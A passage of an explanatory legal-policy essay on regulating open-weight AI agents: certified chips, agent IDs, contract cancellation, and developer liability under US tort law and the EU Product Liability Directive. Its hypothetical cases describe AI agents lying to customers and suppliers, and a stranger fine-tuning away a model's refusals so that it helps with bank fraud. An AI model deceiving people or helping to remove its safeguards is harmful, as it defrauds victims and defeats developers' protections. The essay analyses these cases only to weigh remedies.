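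Identity checks become more useful after someone reports abuse. Suppose a hospital traces an attack to a rented machine. The provider can identify the customer, preserve the machine's contents for the police and shut it down, which stops that copy of the model. The developer can no longer do this. The law could require providers to accept such reports at any hour, respond within a fixed time and offer a quick appeal to customers whose machines had been hacked.

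Requiring providers to inspect private workloads would go much further. A law firm may have chosen an open-weight model so that nobody else could read its clients' contracts, and inspection would expose them to the provider and to anyone who broke into its systems. Inspection would also push criminals towards stolen accounts, foreign providers or their own hardware.

### Chips that run only certified agents

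People who avoid cloud providers still need chips. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI chips are easier to regulate than other parts of AI development, because governments can detect and count them, sellers can deny them to buyers, and few companies make them. They suggest that designers could build chips that refuse to run an AI agent unless a public or private body has certified it as law-following. They cite the iPhone as a precedent, because its hardware helps Apple control which apps people install.

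In a simple version, the certifier might test an agent and sign the fingerprint of its files with a secret key. Before loading a model, the chip would calculate the fingerprint and check the signature. If someone had changed even one weight, the signature would not match and the chip would not run the model. Because this safeguard is outside the weights, fine-tuning could not remove it as it can remove built-in refusals.

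The check would also block the law firm's harmless fine-tuning until the certifier had tested the new version. If the chip allowed small changes, people could use them to remove the refusals. The certificate would also have to cover the model's instructions and tools, because changing these can make the same weights behave differently.

A chip also has no simple way to detect an agent, because it performs arithmetic, and much of the arithmetic in a language model resembles that in image recognition or scientific computing. Someone could disguise an uncertified agent and run it on a chip that allows unfamiliar programs, but blocking all such programs would make the chip useless to many scientists.

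In 2026 the technology was far from ready for such a rule. Casper and colleagues review a related technique, hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure chips. They find it unclear whether locking would help even with a staged release, expect it to be useful at best in niche applications, and warn that smaller developers may not be able to afford the hardware. Locking also cannot protect a model whose weights are already available in ordinary form, as an open-weight model's are.

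Even if new chips were perfect, the old ones would stay in use. Suppose the world has ten million suitable but uncertified chips, and one million of them fail each year. After five years, half would still work and could run any model. Anyone planning a crime could buy one second-hand, and some capable models run on a single chip.

The system could threaten privacy and liberty too. A chip would need regular updates about withdrawn certificates, and a careless design could reveal to the certifier what every owner was running. Whoever controlled the certificates could also disable software used by a newspaper or a political opponent. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that requiring approval for private agents could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty, and that strict limits on possession could create other risks. They point out that if one judge could change how all law-following agents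 interpret a law, that judge's mistakes would affect all of them. They suggest sending disputes over interpretation first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

The proposal is more convincing when applied to governments. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could require federal agencies to run AI agents only on certified chips. An agency can replace its own hardware, and officials have no private right to run whatever they like on it. An outside body would still have to hold the keys to stop agencies from certifying their own agents.

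### Agent IDs

A counterparty can decline to deal with an agent it doesn't trust, even if it controls neither the weights nor the hardware. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to transact with any agent that isn't verifiably law-following. The proof could be an agent ID, a digital credential attesting that the agent had met a minimum standard on tests of law-following.

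Suppose a company's agent offers to sell toner to a government department and sends its ID with the offer. The department's agent checks that a recognised certifier issued the ID and has not withdrawn it, and ends the conversation if the check fails. The company can still run any model it likes, but it needs a certified one to win the contract. Banks and large retailers could adopt the same rule, which would give lawful agents access to more business.

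The check is reliable only if the ID belongs to the model that is actually running. A company could have the original model certified, retrain it and keep using the same ID. Certified chips could confirm which files the company had loaded, but using them would bring back all their problems. A cheaper solution is to issue the ID to a named deployer, who promises to report changes and loses the ID if they don't. This gives established companies a reason to be honest, but is less of a deterrent to a criminal who needs the ID only briefly.

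A dishonest company could also use one agent to break into a rival's computers and learn its prices, and another, with a valid ID, to make a lawful offer based on them. IDs could exclude honest people too. Someone who runs a little-known open-weight model at home may be unable to pay for certification, so a department that refused uncertified agents should still let that person apply in the ordinary way.

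### Cancelling what an agent obtained

The law can also undo a deal after it is made. US contract law already lets people cancel a contract if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced them to agree and they were justified in relying on it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest extending this remedy to people whom an AI henchman induced to enter a disadvantageous contract.

An AI purchasing agent might invent a rival's offer and persuade a supplier to cut its price from $5,200 to $4,800. If the supplier discovers the lie before delivery, it can cancel the sale without finding the model's developer or showing that anyone at the buyer's company intended the deception. The buyer then loses the $400 discount, which removes part of the incentive to use a dishonest agent. Similarly, the seller of the concert tickets could cancel them and return the money without treating the woman as a fraudster.

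The supplier could probably cancel in this case under existing law, because it can identify a specific lie. The new rule would matter more when the supplier suspects misconduct but cannot prove what the agent did. The supplier would then have to show that the agent was not law-following, but the buyer has the weights and logs. A court could presume that the agent was not law-following if the buyer refused to produce its records. But the rule might tempt suppliers who regret a deal to accuse the buyer's agent. Requiring some evidence of unlawful conduct in the deal itself would limit such claims.

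O'Keefe and colleagues propose a similar remedy in public law. US courts can already set aside a federal agency's action if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and they could do the same with a regulatory directive that came substantially from an AI henchman. A business could then resist the directive without first suing the official responsible. The remedy would be less help to someone the police had already arrested because of a directive.

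Cancellation also works only when there is a deal that can still be undone. It cannot reverse a concert that has already taken place or recover a pensioner's savings from a fraudster who has disappeared. Many crimes involve no deal at all, such as when an agent breaks into a hospital's network or someone makes deepfakes at home from a photograph. In the extortion scenario from *Law-Following AI*, the 16-year-old cannot demand an ID before a threat arrives. The only seller in the scenario who could have refused to deal with the agent is the one that sold it his personal data.

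## Liability for harm after release

If nobody stops an agent from breaking the law, the victim can still sue for compensation. Two hypothetical cases show whom the victim could sue and what would have to be proved in court.

In the first case, a developer publishes the weights of a model that refuses to help with fraud. A stranger retrains the model to stop refusing and uploads the modified version. A third person downloads that version, runs it as an agent, and tells it to pose as a bank's security team. The agent persuades a pensioner to transfer $40,000.

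In the second case, nobody changes the model. A shop that sells reconditioned boilers uses it as a sales agent and tells it to clear old stock. Nobody asks the agent to lie, but it assures a customer that a boiler has passed a safety inspection that never took place, and she pays $3,000 for it.

The person who ordered the bank fraud is liable to the pensioner for deceit, but she may never find him or the stranger who removed the model's refusals. Her lawyer will therefore consider a claim against the developer, which is easy to find and has money to pay damages.

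### Duty in American negligence law

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, broke it and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence should be the main basis of liability for developing and releasing broadly capable models. People ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. This duty can include taking care not to give criminals the means to cause such harm. In 2008, for example, Florida's supreme court held that an organisation with anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill.

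The pensioner lost only money, and American law imposes no general duty to take care to avoid causing purely financial loss. Her claim against the developer could therefore fail before the court considered the weights.

Ramakrishnan would partly fill this gap with a new duty for developers to take care not to create and release agents whose actions would be fraud, or another intentional wrong, if a human did them. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for financial losses from an employee's fraud. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan considers a developer even closer to the wrong than an employer, because the developer made the agent.

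Ramakrishnan's proposal would help the boiler customer more than the pensioner, because the developer's training made the sales agent prone to lying, whereas the stranger's actions made the bank fraudster's agent willing to help. He rejects a general duty not to enable other people's fraud, since it could make a programming teacher liable for a student who turned to crime. The pensioner would have to argue that publishing a model whose refusals are so easily removed amounts to releasing a fraudulent agent, which is a very broad reading of the proposal.

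### Breach and causation

If the pensioner gets past this obstacle because the fraud also led to a physical injury, she must then show that the developer was careless. Courts can find that it was careless to supply something at all. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly ask whether a careful developer would have published these weights, and the developer's tests before release would be important evidence for both sides.

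The jury would also weigh the benefits of release, such as independent safety research and better tools for defenders. This makes carelessness hard to prove in an ordinary fraud case, because the ability to write a convincing letter is useful to almost everyone. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that makes sending emails much more efficient. The model would help someone spread malware, but he finds it implausible that the developer should pay merely for releasing it.

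Causation is even harder to prove. If a fraudster who used the model to cheat a pensioner could have used an equally good one from someone else, the release made no difference to the pensioner. Regulators estimate marginal risk across a year, but a liability case depends on which other models that fraudster could have used on the day of the fraud.

The claimant must also connect her loss to the developer's carelessness, not just to the release. If the developer's fault was skipping a test, she has to show that the test would have led the developer to withhold or change the model. The developer could reply that it would have published the model anyway after seeing the result.

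Before a fraud victim can hold a developer liable, she needs to know which model the fraudster's AI agent used. A hosted provider keeps logs, but the only record of an open-weight model's use may be on the fraudster's computer. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose open release, because victims will find it harder to trace harm to the model. But under negligence law, the greater risk of open release also makes a court more likely to find that the developer was careless.

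Courts sometimes relax the rules for proving causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This reasoning could help the pensioner if she had strong evidence of carelessness and knew which model the fraudster used.

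California's supreme court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, recover damages from several companies according to market share, because the women could not identify the manufacturer. Dividing liability this way would work badly for AI models. DES was much the same drug whoever made it, but models differ in how readily and how well they help with fraud. Nobody knows each model's share of fraud, and using downloads instead would charge the most to developers whose models are popular with honest businesses.

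### The two wrongdoers in between

The developer will also argue that the stranger and the fraudster caused the loss. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a later crime does not excuse a careless act if the likelihood of that crime is what made the act careless. Developers would struggle to argue that they could not foresee someone removing a model's refusals, since OpenAI predicted this in the model card for gpt-oss.

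Foreseeable harm alone does not make a developer liable, however. American courts have held that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid licences, even though some buyers will drive dangerously. Ramakrishnan would also shield a developer from liability if it gave its weights to a university that carelessly fine-tuned them to diagnose rare diseases, unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. A developer that publishes its weights has less of an excuse, because it lets anyone have them without checks.

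Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), describe another argument open to developers, which is that a developer that has given up control of a model cannot include safeguards that nobody can remove. This is a good answer to a claim that the developer should have stopped the fraud while it was happening, but a poor one to a claim that it should not have published the weights, since it had full control when it made that decision.

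Ramakrishnan considers the view that developers should never be liable for misuse indefensible, but he leaves open how far their liability should extend. The pensioner would probably lose on these principles. A victim of a biological attack would have a much better case if the developer had known its model made such attacks far easier, because the harm would be physical and the reasons for caution much stronger.

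### Product liability and removed safeguards

Product liability makes businesses that sell or distribute defective products pay for injuries those products cause, sometimes without proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. A California court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one. It is also unclear whether product liability covers developers who give their weights away. Ramakrishnan thinks that a company publishing weights for commercial advantage is arguably distributing a product, but that a developer without a commercial motive almost certainly is not. Even where product liability applies, it generally covers only injury and property damage, so the pensioner could not use it to recover the lost savings.

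If a modified model injures someone, the original developer could point to the changes a stranger made. New York's highest court considered a similar defence in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for an alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, even if the alteration was foreseeable. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests looks much like that alteration, although the factory changed one machine and a modified model can spread to thousands of people.

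The same court limited the defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard his employer had removed. It held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of using a machine without its guard. A warning could have helped the teenager, who might not have understood the risk. It would also help a business that downloads a derivative without realising that it lacks safeguards, but not the pensioner, because the fraudster chose the model for its lack of safeguards.

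### When nobody changed the model

In the boiler case, the developer cannot blame someone who modified the model or a criminal who misused it. The customer's simplest remedy is a claim against the shop, which she can find and which has her money. A Canadian tribunal held a business liable in this way in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. American law may help the customer less if a model makes an unauthorised promise. Ramakrishnan doubts that contract or agency law would hold a business to an offer that its agent made through a malfunction.

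If the boiler leaks carbon monoxide and makes the customer ill, she can also rely on the developer's ordinary duty to avoid physical harm. She may still have trouble proving exactly what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule. When a model acts much as a criminal or fraudster would, or clearly fails to behave as safely as people are entitled to expect, the claimant could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful.

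With an open-weight model, the court would first need to know whether the fault came from the original weights. The shop wrote the agent's standing instructions and might have fine-tuned it. Openness helps the customer here, because her expert can download the original and replay the conversation. Hacker and Holweg would divide liability in roughly this way:

| What the comparison shows | Who is liable |
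|---|---|
| Only the modified model causes the harm | The modifier |
| The original model also produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases | The original developer |
| The original model and the modification both contribute | Potentially both, each for the whole loss |

If the original model invented an inspection in 80 of 1,000 replays, the customer would have good evidence against the developer. In the pensioner's case, the same comparison would nearly always clear the developer, because the original model would refuse to help. But her complaint is that the refusals were too easy to remove, so she would need a tampering test to support it.

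The best-known American lawsuits do not answer these questions because they concern hosted chatbots. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a teenager's estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI rushed the model to market despite objections from safety staff. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks such a defence could invite punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish a defendant and deter others.

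In the copyright case *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The decision gives little guidance on who should compensate the victims when someone retrains a model and uses it for fraud.

### Whether openness should bring immunity

Publishing weights can be generous, and many people benefit without paying. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that this should not protect a developer from liability, because good intentions and public benefits do not remove the usual reasons for requiring care. He compares such protection to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits by people they had harmed.

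In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares donated software to donated food and blood. When judges decide liability under the common law, they disregard whether a gift was charitable. Legislatures later created limited safe harbours. US federal law, for example, protects people who donate apparently wholesome food to charities unless they are grossly negligent or intentionally do harm.

The comparison fits the boiler case well, because the model was faulty when the developer gave it away. The pensioner's case is more like a stranger poisoning good food after it was donated. Even if the developer had no immunity, she would still have to prove duty and causation. Choi's argument would not make every open developer pay for every harm, because a volunteer who took reasonable care would win, though perhaps only after paying for a lawyer.

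Nobel and colleagues worry that broad liability could drive out individual developers and small teams, who often have neither savings nor insurance, and leave the field to large companies. But they also think the present law rewards the wrong kind of openness. A developer that publishes powerful weights without safeguards may face the least legal risk, because it has given up control and harm is hard to trace. Publishing safety evaluations, by contrast, gives claimants evidence to use against the developer.

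They would therefore reduce the legal defences available to people who recklessly distribute dangerous components, and create safe harbours for the transparency outsiders need to check a model. They also consider requiring users to read model cards and vulnerability notices before relying on a model, and to do more when the risk is higher. That would suit the boiler shop better than making the developer responsible for everything.

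A safe harbour for transparency is hard to design. A company could publish a frank report on its model's dangers, release the model anyway and claim protection because it had disclosed them. But if claimants could still use the report to prove what the company knew, the company would have less reason to write it. One compromise would bar claimants from using published test results to obtain punitive damages but let them use the results to seek compensation.

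Small developers could have a separate rule modelled on the one for food donors. Non-commercial projects would be liable only for gross negligence or intentional harm, while companies that publish weights to promote their business would owe ordinary care. Nobel and colleagues add that American courts might treat publishing weights as protected speech, which could limit any of these rules.

### The European directive

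The EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if no one proves they were careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data, but not purely financial loss. The pensioner therefore cannot use it to recover her $40,000, though she might have a claim if the fraudster's agent had also deleted her family photographs. The boiler customer could claim for carbon monoxide poisoning but not for having overpaid.

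Article 2 of the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist who publishes weights, if a court accepts them as free and open-source software. Charging nothing is not enough to qualify for the exclusion, because a business can supply a product commercially for free. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service probably falls within the Directive. If a business builds a hobbyist's model into a commercial product, the business, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the model.

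A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect results from something still within its control, including the lack of an update needed for safety. The Directive defines control to include the ability to supply updates, and an open-weight developer can supply a corrected model. The Directive's preamble indicates that manufacturers should not be liable when owners fail to install an update, so promptly publishing a fix should give the developer some protection.

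This defence would not help the developer in the boiler case if the original weights already tended to invent inspections. The developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this second defence. That argument would be hard to sustain if an expert could reproduce the fault in 80 of 1,000 attempts.

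The stranger in the pensioner's case could become the manufacturer under Article 8, which applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available. Hacker and Holweg normally count the removal of safeguards as a substantial modification. The new manufacturer is liable only for defects connected with the altered part, which in this case would be the missing refusals.

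The developer's licence could change this result. The Directive's definition of control also includes modifications by other people that the manufacturer authorises, but the text does not settle whether a permissive licence counts as authorisation for every modification. A licence such as Apache 2.0 allows anyone to modify the model, so a claimant could argue that the stranger's changes remained within the developer's control. The developer would answer that general permission to modify a model is not approval of a version made for fraud.

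The definition of a substantial modification causes another problem. Under the consumer safety rules that Hacker and Holweg discuss, a change is substantial only if the original risk assessment did not foresee it. A careful developer will have foreseen that someone might remove the model's refusals. If similar wording were read literally, the person who removed them could avoid becoming a manufacturer because the developer had foreseen the change. A court would probably look for another interpretation.

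For purely financial loss, the pensioner has to rely on national law, which would normally require her to prove that the developer was at fault. Germany and some other countries also allow claims when a defendant has breached a statute that protects individuals. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a statute. If the model posed systemic risk and its developer had skipped the required tests, she could try to base a claim on that breach. She would still have to convince the court that the tests were meant to protect people's savings and would have prevented her loss.

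### Defendants who cannot pay

Winning in court helps the pensioner only if someone pays. A judge can order a website to reveal the stranger's account details, but these may lead only to a disposable email address. If the fraudster lives abroad, she may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and he may already have spent the money. Where the law makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, a developer with a small share of the blame could have to pay all of it.

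Large harms can bankrupt even a rich developer. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage, and it can choose among safety programmes of different strengths. The last two columns of the table show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss, first for a developer that is liable for any disaster but can lose no more than its assets, and then for society.

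| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a developer that thinks only about money will choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the developer a reason to do more, because it can avoid liability by being careful. With these figures, his argument holds only in part. If courts require the advanced programme, the developer will adopt it, because spending $50 million to avoid liability is better than an expected cost of $60 million. If courts require the comprehensive programme, complying costs $200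 million, so the developer will again choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. For harm on this scale, a regulator would have to require the comprehensive programme before release. Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that frontier AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs.

Insurance could make more money available to victims, but insurers need to estimate the risk. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, warns that AI companies may be unable to get liability insurance, and that only the richest could manage without it. Open weights make pricing harder, because the developer cannot count the copies, limit their use or withdraw them. One fault can also produce many claims at once. If an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $100 million claim is between 0.1% and 5%, the break-even premium is between $100,000 and $5 million.

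The boiler shop is easier to insure. Its insurer can see how many sales the agent makes, cap the amount covered and require a person to check safety claims. Legislators could make insurance compulsory for businesses whose agents make contracts or spend money, as car insurance is for most drivers. The bank fraudster would not buy a policy, so his victims would need a compensation fund, perhaps paid for by a levy on AI companies. Ramakrishnan sees no obvious reason to limit public compensation to people harmed by AI. A fund would also do little to prevent harm unless companies with worse records paid more into it.

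### Strict liability, warnings and credit for testing

Some scholars favour strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they were careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, argues that negligence law cannot deal with harmful behaviour that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it careless to release such a model at all. He also objects that strict liability charges developers for the harm their models do but gives them no credit for benefits to other people. This objection is particularly strong for open weights, because the developer may earn nothing from most users.

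Weil suggests that governments could subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse useful requests, such as questions about safe medicine doses, if each answer could lead to a lawsuit. A narrower rule might apply strict liability only to exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. That rule would avoid most of these problems, but it would not cover fraud, and the largest disasters could still bankrupt the developer.

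Strict liability makes more sense for commercial deployers, as in the sample rule in *Law-Following AI*. The boiler shop chose to use an agent, profits from its sales, can check what the agent tells customers and can insure against mistakes. A customer who could recover from the shop without proving carelessness would not need to investigate how the developer trained the model. The shop could seek a contribution from the developer if the original weights caused the harm.

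A duty to warn after release would be a small burden on developers. American law already recognises such a duty for some products if the seller learns of a serious risk and can identify and reach the people who need to know. An open-weight developer cannot identify most of its users, but it can put a notice on the download page and ask repositories to pass it on. In a related case in 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew that its search suggestions were damaging people's reputations. Similarly, a developer that learned its model was inventing safety inspections could have to tell users. The warning might protect a customer whose boiler would otherwise go unchecked, but it would not deter someone who uses the model for bank fraud.

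Developers also need a reason to look for faults, but Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage them from investigating risks. Suppose one company tests its model with the refusals removed and records that the model is very good at fraud, while a rival runs no such test. If both release their models and victims sue, the first company's report may help prove that it knew of the danger. Strict liability would not fully solve the problem, according to Ramakrishnan, because evidence of fault can still increase damages.

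A legislature could presume that a developer took reasonable care if an independent tester had examined the model with and without its safeguards, and the developer had published the results and acted on them. A developer that ran no tests would have to prove that its release was reasonable. The presumption should cover only the risks that the tester examined, so passing a test for biological weapons would not protect the developer against the boiler customer's claim. Claimants should also be able to rebut the presumption with evidence that the tests were weak. A developer that discovered a serious fault after release and did not disclose it should lose the presumption for any harm that followed.
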